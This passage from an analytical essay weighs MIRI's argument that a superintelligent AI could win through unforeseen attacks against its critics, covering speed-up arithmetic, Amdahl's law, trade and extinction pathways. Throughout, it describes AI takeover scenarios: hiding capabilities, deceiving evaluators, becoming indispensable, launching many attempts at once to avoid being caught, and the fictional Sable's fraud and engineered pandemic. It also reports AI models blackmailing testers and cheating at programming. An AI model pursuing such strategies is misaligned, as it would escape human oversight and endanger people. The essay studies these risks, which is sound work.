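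Chess players also know all the rules, whereas nobody knows all the rules of physics, biology or psychology. Yudkowsky imagines people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They would understand a plan to bring cold water from the river. But they could not have thought of an air conditioner, and if someone showed them a drawing of one, they would not see why cold air should come out of it, because it depends on facts about gases and heat that nobody had discovered.

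Yudkowsky repeats the example in *AGI ruin*, an edited version of which is on MIRI's website, and applies it to the human mind. He cites optical illusions, hypnosis and mania as evidence that brains can behave in ways that are hard to explain. He therefore expects a superintelligence to be able to defeat people by "magic", a strategy that they could watch from beginning to end without understanding why it worked. His examples show that human minds have weaknesses that scientists poorly understand, but not that someone could use them to reliably control a person, let alone a government.

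If Yudkowsky is right, people could not protect themselves by checking an AI's plans before it carried them out. He argues that if human reviewers can foresee all the effects of a plan, the AI is much weaker than they are in that field. Checking is sometimes far easier than inventing. A computer can verify a mathematical proof that no human could have found, because it only has to check that each step follows the rules of logic, but there is no similar procedure for checking what an action will do to the world.

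A superintelligence could also invent new technology, which MIRI calls the core reason to expect it to win a conflict with humans decisively. MIRI compares this conflict to one between an eleventh-century army and a twenty-first-century one. An eleventh-century commander might have prepared for a hundred dangers, such as better archers, higher siege towers or a traitor at the gate, without thinking of aircraft or radio.

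The comparison slightly overstates the power of intelligence, because a modern army has factories, fuel, spare parts and hundreds of thousands of trained people as well as modern knowledge. A few modern engineers stranded in the eleventh century would know about aircraft but would struggle to build one. A new superintelligence would be better placed because modern industry would already exist, but it would still have to gain the use of it.

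### A thousand years of thought in five weeks

To illustrate how quickly such an advantage might appear, MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who work day and night at ten thousand times the speed of ordinary people. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking, which MIRI rounds to two hundred. They would get through a thousand years, roughly the time between MIRI's two armies, in a little over five weeks.

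MIRI bases the comparison on the speed advantage of transistors over neurons. Yudkowsky had worked out a higher figure in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse uses over a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. He concluded that it was physically possible for a brain to run a million times faster than a human one, which would let it do a year's thinking every 31 seconds.

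The figure of ten thousand is well below what Yudkowsky thinks physics allows, but it is an assumption, not an estimate of how fast any real AI would think. A single thought takes many operations, and the number depends on how the AI works, so nobody can calculate how fast an AI would do scientific work from transistor speed alone.

MIRI also treats the two hundred years of thought as two hundred years of scientific progress, though it admits that waiting for experiments would slow the AI down. Thinking faster also doesn't necessarily mean thinking better. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whom Yudkowsky quotes in the 2008 chapter, asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. MIRI's imaginary nation avoids this problem because its citizens are already brilliant. MIRI regards even that nation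 as a minimum, since digital minds might have better ideas than any human and share them more fully.

### Why the attack might come without warning

MIRI expects a superintelligence to avoid any fight it might lose, and to hide its abilities and intentions until it could strike decisively or had reached a position from which nobody could remove it. It might reach such a position by escaping notice or by becoming too useful to switch off. Defenders normally learn about an enemy's methods from its early attacks, but on this account there would be no early attacks.

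Weaker systems could still provide warnings. MIRI says that the first AIs to try deceiving their evaluators are bad at it, and worries that observers will therefore dismiss the problem when they should be alarmed. The disagreement is then partly about how people would respond to a failed deception. If they took it seriously, the years in which AIs were bad at lying would be very valuable.

MIRI also thinks that people underestimate exponential growth. Many takeover scenarios involve something that makes copies of itself, and such things can go from rare to common suddenly. Suppose a machine could build a copy of itself in a day, and every copy did the same. There would be about a million machines after twenty days, a billion after thirty, and a trillion after forty. Real machines would eventually run short of materials or energy, but by then it might be too late to stop them.

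Finally, a superintelligence could prepare several ways of taking over at once, and people would have to stop all of them. This is slightly at odds with the emphasis on secrecy, because each extra plot gives people another chance to notice. An AI that depended on staying hidden might prefer to prepare a single plot carefully.

### From design advice to a case for stopping

Yudkowsky had made most of this argument by 2008, but he drew a different lesson from it. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he suggested that an AI would be more like a different species than the civilisation from the future that some people imagine. Humans would be in the position of a wolf, which doesn't understand how a gun works or what kind of effort goes into making one. He complained that people usually imagine a hostile AI as a human genius who makes a fortune on the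 stock market or leads a political movement. He thought they liked this picture because a frightening but beatable enemy makes a good story.

He did describe one way an AI might get from thinking to acting. It would use each ability it had to acquire another, changing course whenever something blocked it, until it could alter the physical world about as fast as it could think. After that, everything would happen at the AI's speed, and people would have no time to react. He imagined that this might take about a week, but did not put much weight on the details. He wrote that he was "not that smart" and might have come up with something better if he had thousands of years to think.

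He also warned readers about detailed stories. Each added detail makes a story less likely to be true, yet people often find the longer version more believable. If a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan has only a 33% chance. An AI that could replace a failed step with another would do better, so Yudkowsky cared more about the AI's ability to find new routes than about any particular route.

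In 2008 Yudkowsky used this argument mainly to advise designers. He told them to assume that a hostile AI would have absolute power, because a design that was safe only while the AI was weak was a bad one. He thought the essential protection was to build an AI that did not want to hurt anyone, and his institute was then trying to work out how. MIRI no longer expects anyone to manage this in time, so the same argument now points towards halting AI development.

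*AGI ruin* makes the argument more bluntly. Yudkowsky writes that a powerful enough mind with even a moderately good channel for influencing the world would have little difficulty gaining overwhelming abilities that did not depend on human infrastructure. In his example, a system that can only communicate gets people to help it acquire its own physical tools without their knowing what they are helping. He calls this a lower bound, because a superintelligence should be able to find a way at least as good as one a human can think of.

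Critics used to object that one step in the scenario required solving a scientific problem that might be beyond even a superintelligence without planet-sized computers. AI has since made great progress on that problem, and Yudkowsky remarks that he hears the objection less often. His point is fair, but the other steps are no more certain than before. The scenario sets a lower bound on what an AI could do only if the scenario would work, and nobody has built the tools it depends on.

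### What the story of Sable is for

The takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much longer and slower. According to the outline in *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, Sable, the AI in the story, becomes capable of strategic deception and spends a few years gathering resources by fraud and theft. It then secretly causes a worldwide medical emergency that it alone can partly relieve. Human institutions begin to collapse, and desperate people hoping for treatment give Sable more and more computing power, which it uses to build robots that can do people's work. When it no longer needs anyone, it makes itself far more intelligent and consumes the Earth.

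Most people in the book's story never learn that they have an enemy, and there is no film-style war between people and machines. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025), an interview with Yudkowsky and Soares for the news site Semafor, describes humanity's end in the book as horrific but without much drama. The AI, Sable, depends on human labour and electricity for much of the story, so the plot also shows how an AI might keep people working for it until it could replace them.

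On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose the story's setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They do not offer the story as a forecast. They made Galvanic, the company that creates Sable, fairly careful to give Sable a challenge. No other AI in the story is as smart as Sable, partly because they think that is realistic.

They explain the slow pace in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, another page on the site. They wanted a plausible scenario that was especially slow and comprehensible. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself as much as possible. Sable might then have become superintelligent at once, and the story could have skipped most of its plot. They compare such a leap to the morning of 6 August 1945, when the world woke up to news of the atomic bomb.

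The story is meant to show that at least one path to disaster exists and that a reader can follow it without believing in anything magical. It cannot show an attack that no human foresaw, because two humans wrote it. If a critic finds a good way to stop Sable, as Kraus may have done, the story becomes less convincing, but the argument about unforeseen attacks is unaffected. Similarly, a reader who finds Sable's rise believable has learned little about whether a real superintelligence could find a route that nobody has thought of.

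Some readers find this frustrating. Albergotti shares the Mechanize essay's complaint that nobody can disprove the argument, and he considers the outcome very unlikely. The semi-outsider review is by a self-described lay reader from rural Spain, who felt that he had to believe in too many unlucky circumstances at once to accept the book's argument: nobody can test the danger safely, see inside the AI or undo a mistake, and the catastrophe comes suddenly. He found this more like theology than science. Even so, he put the risk at about one in five, which he called absurdly high.

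The unlucky circumstances he complains about are not independent, which partly answers his complaint. An AI much cleverer than the people watching it will for that reason be harder to understand, better at hiding and harder to stop. But the case then depends even more on how much cleverer the AI is.

### From an unforeseen attack to control of the world

MIRI often goes quickly from the claim that a superintelligence would surprise people to the claim that everyone would die. There are three separate conclusions here, and each needs a premise that the one before it does not supply:

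1. *There is an attack that people have not foreseen and could not stop.* For this to be true, the world must still contain weaknesses or possible technologies that people don't know about, and the AI must be clever enough to find one it can use.
2. *The attack lets the AI take control of the world.* Here the AI must be able to carry it out with the resources it actually has, and keep its advantage before people or other AIs can recover.
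3. *Everyone dies.* This also requires the AI to have some reason to kill people, or to do things that kill them, and not enough reason to keep them alive.

The easiest of these claims to accept is that some unforeseen attack exists. Human enemies often surprise each other using only human intelligence. But most surprises do not decide a war. For instance, an AI could find a new way to steal money and still be far from ruling people.

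Whether an AI that can surprise humans could also take control from them depends partly on its starting position. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "Superintelligence is not omnipotence" and gives the example of a chess player stronger than any human, who can still lose if they start without a queen. It also notes that AlphaZero found no secret attack that was impossible to defend against. People mostly play chess as they did before, though they push one of the edge pawns a little more often and worry a little less about sacrificing pawns to restrict an opponent.

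MIRI could reply that we shouldn't expect secret attacks in chess, because it has few rules and people have studied it for centuries. The missing queen is harder to dismiss. How much that handicap matters depends on the opponent, since a master can give a beginner a queen and still win. A newly built AI would also start with a handicap, because it would have no army or legal rights and would run on computers that somebody else owns. Whether it could overcome this depends on whether its advantage over humanity would be as large as a master's over a beginner, or only as large as one master's over another.

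MIRI expects the gap between superintelligence and humans to be enormous. Malo Bourgon told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants could develop technologies that are hard to imagine now. Whoever had such a system would, in principle, "probably have a decisive advantage over all other actors in the world". The online *Resources for Chapter 6*, which accompany the book's chapter "We'd Lose", are similarly cautious, calling it a dicey affair to try to contain a superintelligence or keep up with it. Humanity's head start would probably not help much if the gap were as large as Bourgon describes, but if it were smaller, the AI might need years of human cooperation, giving people years in which to catch it.

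### Why people would die without malice

An AI that could take over the world would not necessarily kill anyone. In 2008, Yudkowsky described the mistake of assuming that an AI would do something because it could, which he called the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy. A superintelligence could bake an enormous cheesecake, but that is no reason to expect it to. MIRI therefore has to explain why an AI with no hatred of people would want to do things that kill them.

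MIRI does not claim to know what ultimate goals such an AI would have. Similarly, nobody watching natural selection could have guessed that it would produce animals that enjoy slapstick comedy and prefer their ice cream frozen. But resources and control, like staying switched on, would help almost any AI achieve its goals, and MIRI sees three ways in which pursuing them would be fatal to humanity.

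In the simplest case, the AI would use what people need to live. Air, water, sunlight, food and human bodies are all matter or energy that could serve some other purpose. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2008 chapter that the AI would neither hate nor love people, but that they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else", a line that MIRI still quotes. Soares said on Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

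An AI might also want to remove people as rivals. Even if they could not defeat it themselves, they might build a second superintelligence that could. MIRI thinks the AI would probably prevent this if it had an easy way to do so. However, it could do much the same by destroying the chip factories and watching everyone closely. People would then lose control of their future but survive, so this motive leads to extinction only if killing everyone is easier or more reliable than stopping them from building a rival.

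The remaining danger is that the AI would wipe people out by accident, or at least without caring. Even if it saw them as no threat, it might build machines that build more machines, at a rate that keeps doubling. MIRI says the waste and heat from construction on that scale could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months. This is the only case in which even a very powerful AI with no interest in using the atoms in human bodies would kill everyone, but it assumes that the AI would build on Earth without limit when it could also build elsewhere.

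Some optimists hope that people would remain useful, citing David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either design 100 chips or repair 100 pumps, while a person can either design one chip or repair ten pumps. The machine gives up one chip design for each pump it repairs, but the person gives up only a tenth of one. If the machine gives the person half a chip design for each pump the person repairs, both are better off.

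The law shows that the machine does better by trading with the person than by ignoring them, but not that it does better by trading than by taking what they have. If the food, land and energy that support one person could run a second machine, the first machine would get 100 repaired pumps an hour from those resources instead of ten, with nobody to pay. MIRI's example is the horse. After people invented the car, they replaced horses instead of continuing to trade with them, and turned many of the surplus animals into glue.

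MIRI thinks most possible goals would lead an AI to treat people the same way. As Soares told Albergotti, "happy, healthy, flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem". MIRI adds that not knowing what the AI will want does not make the odds even, just as a lottery ticket does not have a 50% chance of winning merely because it will either win or lose.

But an AI's goals would come, however unreliably, from training on human writing and human approval, rather than being picked at random from all possible goals. Horses did not die out when the car arrived, and MIRI itself says that their survival from then on depended on how much people cared about them, not on their usefulness. People who cared only a little about horses in general still kept some. An AI that cared about people as weakly might leave some of them alive, perhaps in conditions they would hate.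 To predict extinction, MIRI has to hold that training would probably not give an AI even that much concern for people.

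## Objections to the claim about unforeseen attacks

An AI that surprised everyone would still have to carry out its plan. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) complains that most predictions of extinction explain at enormous length how a machine could become superintelligent and misaligned, but cover how it would kill everyone in two or three vague paragraphs. He doubts that a machine could wipe out humanity this decade or in the foreseeable future, though he has always assumed that people could build one better than the best humans, and he is not arguing for building it quickly.

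His main target is *AI 2027*, an influential scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. In one of its endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

### Physical work takes time

Kaveh thinks such scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer to hack. Software can cross the world in a second, but hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time. An AI that planned to strike everywhere at once would also have to keep its preparations secret, which he thinks would be logistically impossible. For the same reasons he rejects the comparison with chess, in which the better player only has to choose better moves.

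MIRI accepts part of this objection. It says that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours would not necessarily develop technology 10,000 times as fast, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times faster. The driver would still meet traffic and have to walk round the shop.

Computer engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much such delays matter. Let f be the share of a project that has to go at its old speed, such as waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set, and suppose an AI does everything else 10,000 times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

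1 / (f + (1 − f)/10,000)

The table applies this to a thousand years of human progress, which is roughly the gap between MIRI's medieval and modern armies.

| Share of work left at its old speed | Overall speed-up | Time for a thousand years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10-fold | 100 years |
| 1% | about 99-fold | 10 years |
| 0.1% | about 909-fold | 13 months |
| 0.01% | about 5,000-fold | 10 weeks |
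| none | 10,000-fold | 5 weeks |

If faster thinking can't speed up a tenth of the work, an infinitely fast AI would finish only slightly sooner than one that thinks 10,000 times faster than a human. To keep even half of its speed advantage, the 10,000-times-faster AI would have to reduce that slow share to about one part in ten thousand.

MIRI replies that a superintelligence would find ways to shorten the slow part. Software developers at Google test several designs a day because tests cost them little, while the designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations so that they need fewer expensive tests. To a mind that thinks very fast, every test is slow, so it would have time to plan every project as carefully as a space probe. MIRI also expects it to favour very small machinery, which can run experiments and build things much faster than human-scale machines.

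These savings would multiply. Suppose a project takes a hundred hours, ten of them spent on tests. If better planning removes nine of those ten hours and smaller equipment does the remaining tests ten times faster, the speed-up rises from about 10-fold to about 900-fold. Extra thinking takes the AI very little time, so this is a good reply to anyone who assumes that slow work would keep its present share of a project.

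But space probes are an awkward example for MIRI. Yudkowsky uses the loss of Mars Observer to show that careful engineers who understand the physics can still fail at something they have never tried under real conditions. A superintelligence that had only simulated its attack on humanity would face the same problem. Its simulations would be only as accurate as the knowledge that went into them, and although it would presumably make fewer mistakes than NASA, nobody knows how many fewer.

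The delays would also depend on the method of attack. Stealing money or deceiving an official takes hardly any laboratory work, so Kaveh's objection does little to rule out an attack that begins this way. The objection matters more once the AI has to manage without people, because by then it would need mines, power stations, chip factories and machines to maintain them all.

How long this would take depends on how quickly robots could build more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years. The essay *the industrial explosion* tentatively estimates that a doubling might take about a year with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to do the thinking. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) mentions a shorter estimate by Damon Binder, who designed a simple solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double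 the system in a matter of weeks.

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. That would take sixty years at the recent pace, ten years at one doubling a year, or about seven months at one every three weeks. Kaveh's argument is strong if sixty years is close to the truth, but much weaker if seven months is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that people have thought hard about how capable AIs might become but have barely tried to work out how difficult particular technologies would be to build.

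### Slow institutions and the off switch

People also cause delays. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and that people should not treat it as akin to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), all three criticise the belief that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles. They note that many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics share this belief.

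Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They also ask whether regulators could make trials faster without defeating the trials' purpose.

This is a strong argument against forecasts that AI will soon cure nearly every disease, but a weaker one against MIRI. A drug company waits for approval because it wants to sell its drug legally, but an AI that meant to seize power would not wait for approval. Slow institutions could even help it, since a government that takes three years to agree on a rule may be just as slow to agree that something is wrong.

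Slow adoption would also protect people by limiting what AI controlled when a superintelligence arrived. The superintelligence would be in a far weaker position if people still ran the power grid, the ports and the army than if governments and companies had already handed these over to AI. MIRI also worries about AI gaining this kind of control. It expects AI to become more entangled with the world economy, which would make advanced systems increasingly costly to shut down, and it thinks the chance to keep critical infrastructure independent of AI may be passing.

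Some people think switching the AI off would be easy. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, observes that today's AI needs humans to supply electricity, hardware and maintenance around the clock, and that anybody unhappy with it can unplug it. Gyges would start to worry about an AI that could get its own electricity, parts and guarded warehouse. That is a fair description of AI today, but companies already rent all these things to strangers over the internet, so an AI with money might get them without building anything. People would also have to know they should unplug it, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to stay hidden or become indispensable until it no longer mattered. Even if one company recognised the danger and stopped, MIRI says, less careful companies could carry on.

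### How many attempts an AI would get

MIRI says that an AI could prepare many takeover attempts and that "only one of them needs to work". Repeated attempts can make success likely even when each one will probably fail. For example, if each of twenty attempts had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), whether or not the others failed, the chance that all twenty would fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The AI would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

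The attempts might not be independent, however. They could all rely on the same mistaken belief, for instance that people would obey forged orders, or that a certain kind of machine would work outside the laboratory. In the extreme case, every outcome depends on whether one shared assumption is true, so either all twenty attempts succeed or all twenty fail, and the chance of any success stays at 5%. A clever AI would try to vary its plans, but it would have designed them all itself, and it couldn't correct a mistake it hadn't noticed.

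Failed attempts could also expose the AI. Suppose it makes its attempts one after another, and each has a 5% chance of success, a 10% chance that people catch the AI and stop it for good, and an 85% chance of failing unnoticed. Its chance of succeeding within twenty attempts falls to about 32%. Further attempts could not raise that above one third, because the AI is twice as likely to be caught as to succeed on each attempt.

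An AI that knew these odds would probably not make its attempts one at a time. It might prepare quietly and launch them all at once, as MIRI suggests, leaving people no time to learn from the first failure. But then it would have to keep twenty sets of preparations secret, so Kaveh's point about logistics applies again.

None of this refutes MIRI, which would put a single well-planned attack's chance of success far above 5%. If that chance were 90%, the AI would hardly need a second attack. The number of possible attacks makes a large difference only if each has a modest chance of working, they do not share a flaw, and failures go unnoticed. MIRI's confidence that the AI would win therefore has to come mostly from how much cleverer it expects the AI to be.

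### What no intelligence could predict

Even an extremely clever AI could not predict everything. In chaotic systems, tiny differences in the starting conditions grow so fast that precise long-range prediction is impossible. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses pinball as an example in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023). Each time the ball bounces off a round bumper, any error in the estimate of its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. An initial error the width of an atom would then be more than two centimetres, about the size of a bumper, making the prediction worthless.

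Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would allow someone to predict only about four more bounces. Below the scale of an atom, quantum physics limits how precisely the position can be measured, and no amount of intelligence could change this.

If human affairs are partly chaotic, a superintelligence could not work out today what every government would do next year, but it might not need to. It could adjust its plans as events unfolded, just as good pinball players use the flippers to correct the ball's course though they cannot predict its next twelve bounces. MIRI describes a goal-directed AI as one that changes its plans whenever something gets in the way. A superintelligence could also avoid plans that depended on unpredictable details.

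An AI that corrects its plan as it goes along has to act in the world and see what happens, and people could notice those actions. An AI that had to strike once, without warning, would depend much more on predicting people's reactions correctly. Chaos is therefore a more serious objection to a perfect surprise attack than to a long campaign in which the AI could learn from its setbacks.

### Defenders would have AI too

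Several companies have been building advanced AI systems at about the same time, unlike in the book's story, where Sable is much smarter than any other AI. People could use some of these systems for defence. Kapoor and colleagues favour a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Defenders with good AI could look for weaknesses that no human had thought of, so they might find attacks that people could not list themselves.

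This has already happened on a small scale in computer security. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recall that Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to hack about as well as a nation state. The company then started Project Glasswing to head off a crisis, they write, and organisations in the project used the same hacking ability to find flaws in their software before somebody else did.

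After a flaw is found, someone still has to write the repair, test it and install it in hospitals and power stations, which may take months. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. The slow institutions that Kapoor and colleagues describe would delay defenders at least as much as attackers. This may be why the researchers want to reform institutions as well as rely on them.

MIRI's deeper reason for doubt is that if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, nobody can be sure that a defending superintelligence is on humanity's side. People could use weaker AIs that seemed safer, but these would have to catch something much cleverer than themselves. MIRI makes a similar argument against using unaligned AIs to do alignment research.

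Using AIs to defend against an attack would work best if the most capable AI were only slightly ahead of other AIs that people had good reason to trust. It would help little if one system pulled far ahead in a few weeks. An intelligence explosion might produce such a lead, but many critics who put their hopes in AI defenders also expect progress to be gradual. Their views are consistent, but this means the disagreement about defence is largely a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

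### Killing everyone is harder than winning

An AI could defeat every army without killing every human. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (2025) studied the further step to extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. For each of three existing dangers (nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate changes to the climate), they asked what an AI would have to do to kill everyone.

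They could not show that an AI would definitely be able to cause extinction in any of the three cases, but they could not rule it out either. Extinction would be hard to cause because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the whole planet. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would still leave 800,000, many of them on remote islands or in other places hard to reach. To kill everyone, the AI would need to have that goal, gain control of important physical systems, get people to help it while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running once nobody was left to maintain it.

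MIRI could fairly object that RAND chose dangers humans had already thought of, whereas MIRI's claim is about dangers they had not. A medieval scholar asked to list every way of destroying a city would have missed the atomic bomb. But part of RAND's result applies to any weapon, because an AI that wanted everyone dead would still have to reach people scattered across the planet and then keep itself running without human help.

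The study is less informative about what might happen after an AI had taken control. The AI would be in no hurry by then, and it would not have to kill anyone deliberately. MIRI expects people to die as a side effect of the AI building things and using resources. If that heated or poisoned the whole Earth, it could kill people on a Pacific island as easily as people in a city.

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, describe a path to extinction that needs no decisive attack. They wrote the paper to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they sort the possibilities by whether states, other institutions, individuals, the AI itself or no one intends the killing. In their unintentional scenario, robots become common assistants and gain legal rights, and AI systems can eventually hold public office. Robots do nearly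 all the work and buy most of what the economy produces. In more and more regions, covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. The people who protest are outnumbered and have no economic or political power. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of those who remain have starved or died of other side effects of the machine economy.

Critch and Tsimerman present this as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, and voters could refuse at several steps. They also count the death of almost everyone as omnicide, whereas MIRI predicts that everyone would die. Still, the scenario shows that the difficulty of hunting down every survivor does not guarantee safety. Whether people still own the land that feeds them may matter more in the long run.

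### Whether trade would protect people

Their scenario also shows a gap in the most popular economic argument for optimism. Under the law of comparative advantage, people would always have something to sell, even to a machine that was better than them at everything, but they might not earn enough to buy the food they need to live. If an acre of land earned more as a solar farm than any family could pay for the wheat grown on it, the family would go hungry even if every trade was voluntary.

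MIRI points out that a strong enough AI could also take what it wanted instead of trading. Suppose an AI would get 60 units of whatever it values by trading with people and 100 by taking everything. If it would lose 50 units to the damage and risk of a conflict, taking everything would leave it with 50, so it would do better to trade. If it would lose only 30, it would be left with 70 and do better to take everything. The losses from conflict would presumably shrink as the AI grew stronger and people came to depend on it more, so people might be safe for years but not permanently.

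MIRI expects an AI to replace people as people replaced horses with machines, for instance by running more copies of itself instead of hiring human scientists. But unlike horses, people will begin with all the property, and they make the laws and command the armies. As long as those institutions work, people can penalise an AI that cheats them. They could also offer an AI a share of the world's resources in return for its cooperation. An AI with modest aims might well prefer this to a risky attempt at takeover, particularly if its chance of success were closer to 32% than to 90%.

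Such a bargain would depend on people being able to enforce it, or on the AI keeping its word when they no longer could. In the second case, people would again be relying on the AI's goals, and MIRI does not think anyone knows how to give it good ones. It is therefore most reasonable to hope for trade with AIs that are powerful enough to be useful but still too weak to win.

### Evidence that could count against MIRI

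As many of these replies show, when a critic finds a problem with one route to extinction, MIRI can answer that a superintelligence would find another. If that answer is always available, no engineering study or record of good behaviour could count against the claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu make this complaint in their essay for Mechanize. They accept that Yudkowsky and Soares cannot produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, and that demanding one would be unreasonable. But they want a theory that also makes predictions about earlier systems, so that people can check it.

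Some critics compare the argument to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. What people have seen so far would fit many motives, including generosity and murder, but nobody takes the poisoning explanation seriously without some specific sign of murderous intent. These critics think it is just as implausible that millions of friendly chatbots are hiding murderous plans.

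The comparison works well against the claim that present AIs are secretly plotting, but MIRI's argument about the future does not require that claim. An AI that could not take over the world would gain nothing by trying, so both MIRI and its critics should expect few attempts from weak systems. People also know a great deal about their colleagues' motives from a lifetime among other humans, but they have no such experience with AIs that could rule the world.

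Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize also examine the evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares do offer. The book's online supplement lists cases in which AI models blackmailed people in tests, cheated at programming or flattered users into delusions, and one in which the chatbot Grok made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say such behaviour is to be expected from systems with alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors answer that it is rare and that all of it is recognisably human, since people also cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human. This is a good reason to doubt that the drives are alien, but a superintelligence with some of the worst human motives could be as dangerous as one with strange ones.

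The essay's most useful suggestion is that AIs will go through a period when they are too powerful to switch off like a tool but not powerful enough to take over, and that people can watch what goes wrong during that period and correct it. It gives Microsoft as an example of something that already has this much power. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare relying on slow progress to raising enslaved dragons, which will one day join together to roast their keepers however slowly they grew up. The essay replies that people can learn little about AI from imaginary animals.

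If this middle period does occur, it should also provide evidence about unforeseen attacks. On MIRI's view, as AIs become steadily better than the people and programs guarding against them, they should win more and more often through attacks the guards had not foreseen, well before they could take over the world. Researchers could test this in contained contests by giving the defenders time to prepare for every attack they could think of, then widening the gap in ability. If the defenders kept winning as the gap grew, MIRI ought to become less confident. The results would be some evidence, but imperfect, because any contest has boundaries and MIRI's argument is about a world without them.

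Engineering studies could provide another kind of evidence. Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, stating assumptions about the number and speed of the available AIs, and estimating how long the AIs would take to build it. Epoch AI cites encouraging precedents, though it admits to having picked the successes. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space.

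Epoch AI also responds to the argument that predicting a superintelligence is like a beginner predicting a grandmaster's moves. Researchers can start with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If these could build a dangerous technology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs surely could too. If they could not, the smarter AIs still might, but this would show that MIRI's conclusion depends on AIs far beyond the best human experts. The argument could then turn to whether such AIs are likely.

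Critics should be careful about what they infer from things that have not happened yet. El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025) that nobody had observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in an AI in the sixty years since I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion. He concluded that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. Within a year, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI and hacked other companies. These agents did not come close to taking over the world, but the incident showed that arguments based on what no AI has done can quickly go out of date.

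Ege Erdil, a critic of the book who co-wrote the Mechanize essay, still concedes a good deal. He debated Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought that society needed a plan in either case. They also disagreed about how well such AIs would treat people, and whether the good behaviour of most present AIs is much evidence of how well they would.

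MIRI concedes that part of this question cannot be tested safely. It writes that any theory linking an AI's behaviour in training to its behaviour with real power can "fundamentally only be tested once", when the AI is much smarter than people and sees a real chance to take over. This also applies to theories that predict the AI will be kind. Barnett and his co-authors are right that MIRI's near-certainty does not rest on successful tests, but their own optimism about superintelligence has not been tested in that situation either.

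Other parts of MIRI's case are easier to check. Kapoor and colleagues have begun to measure whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, where success can't be verified automatically. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on such tasks and its results on tasks with easily verified answers. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by the most advanced agents. Taking over the world is about as open-ended as a task can be, so a lasting gap would be evidence against MIRI's picture of an AI that masters every strategically important skill soon after it matches people. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials regularly with better models.

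## What AI systems did in 2026 and how each side reads it

As far as anyone knows, no AI tried to take over the world in 2026, so the year's events could not settle MIRI's central claim. But they provided better evidence about whether capable systems pursue aims their developers did not choose, and whether they get past defences in ways nobody had prepared for.

### The attack on Hugging Face

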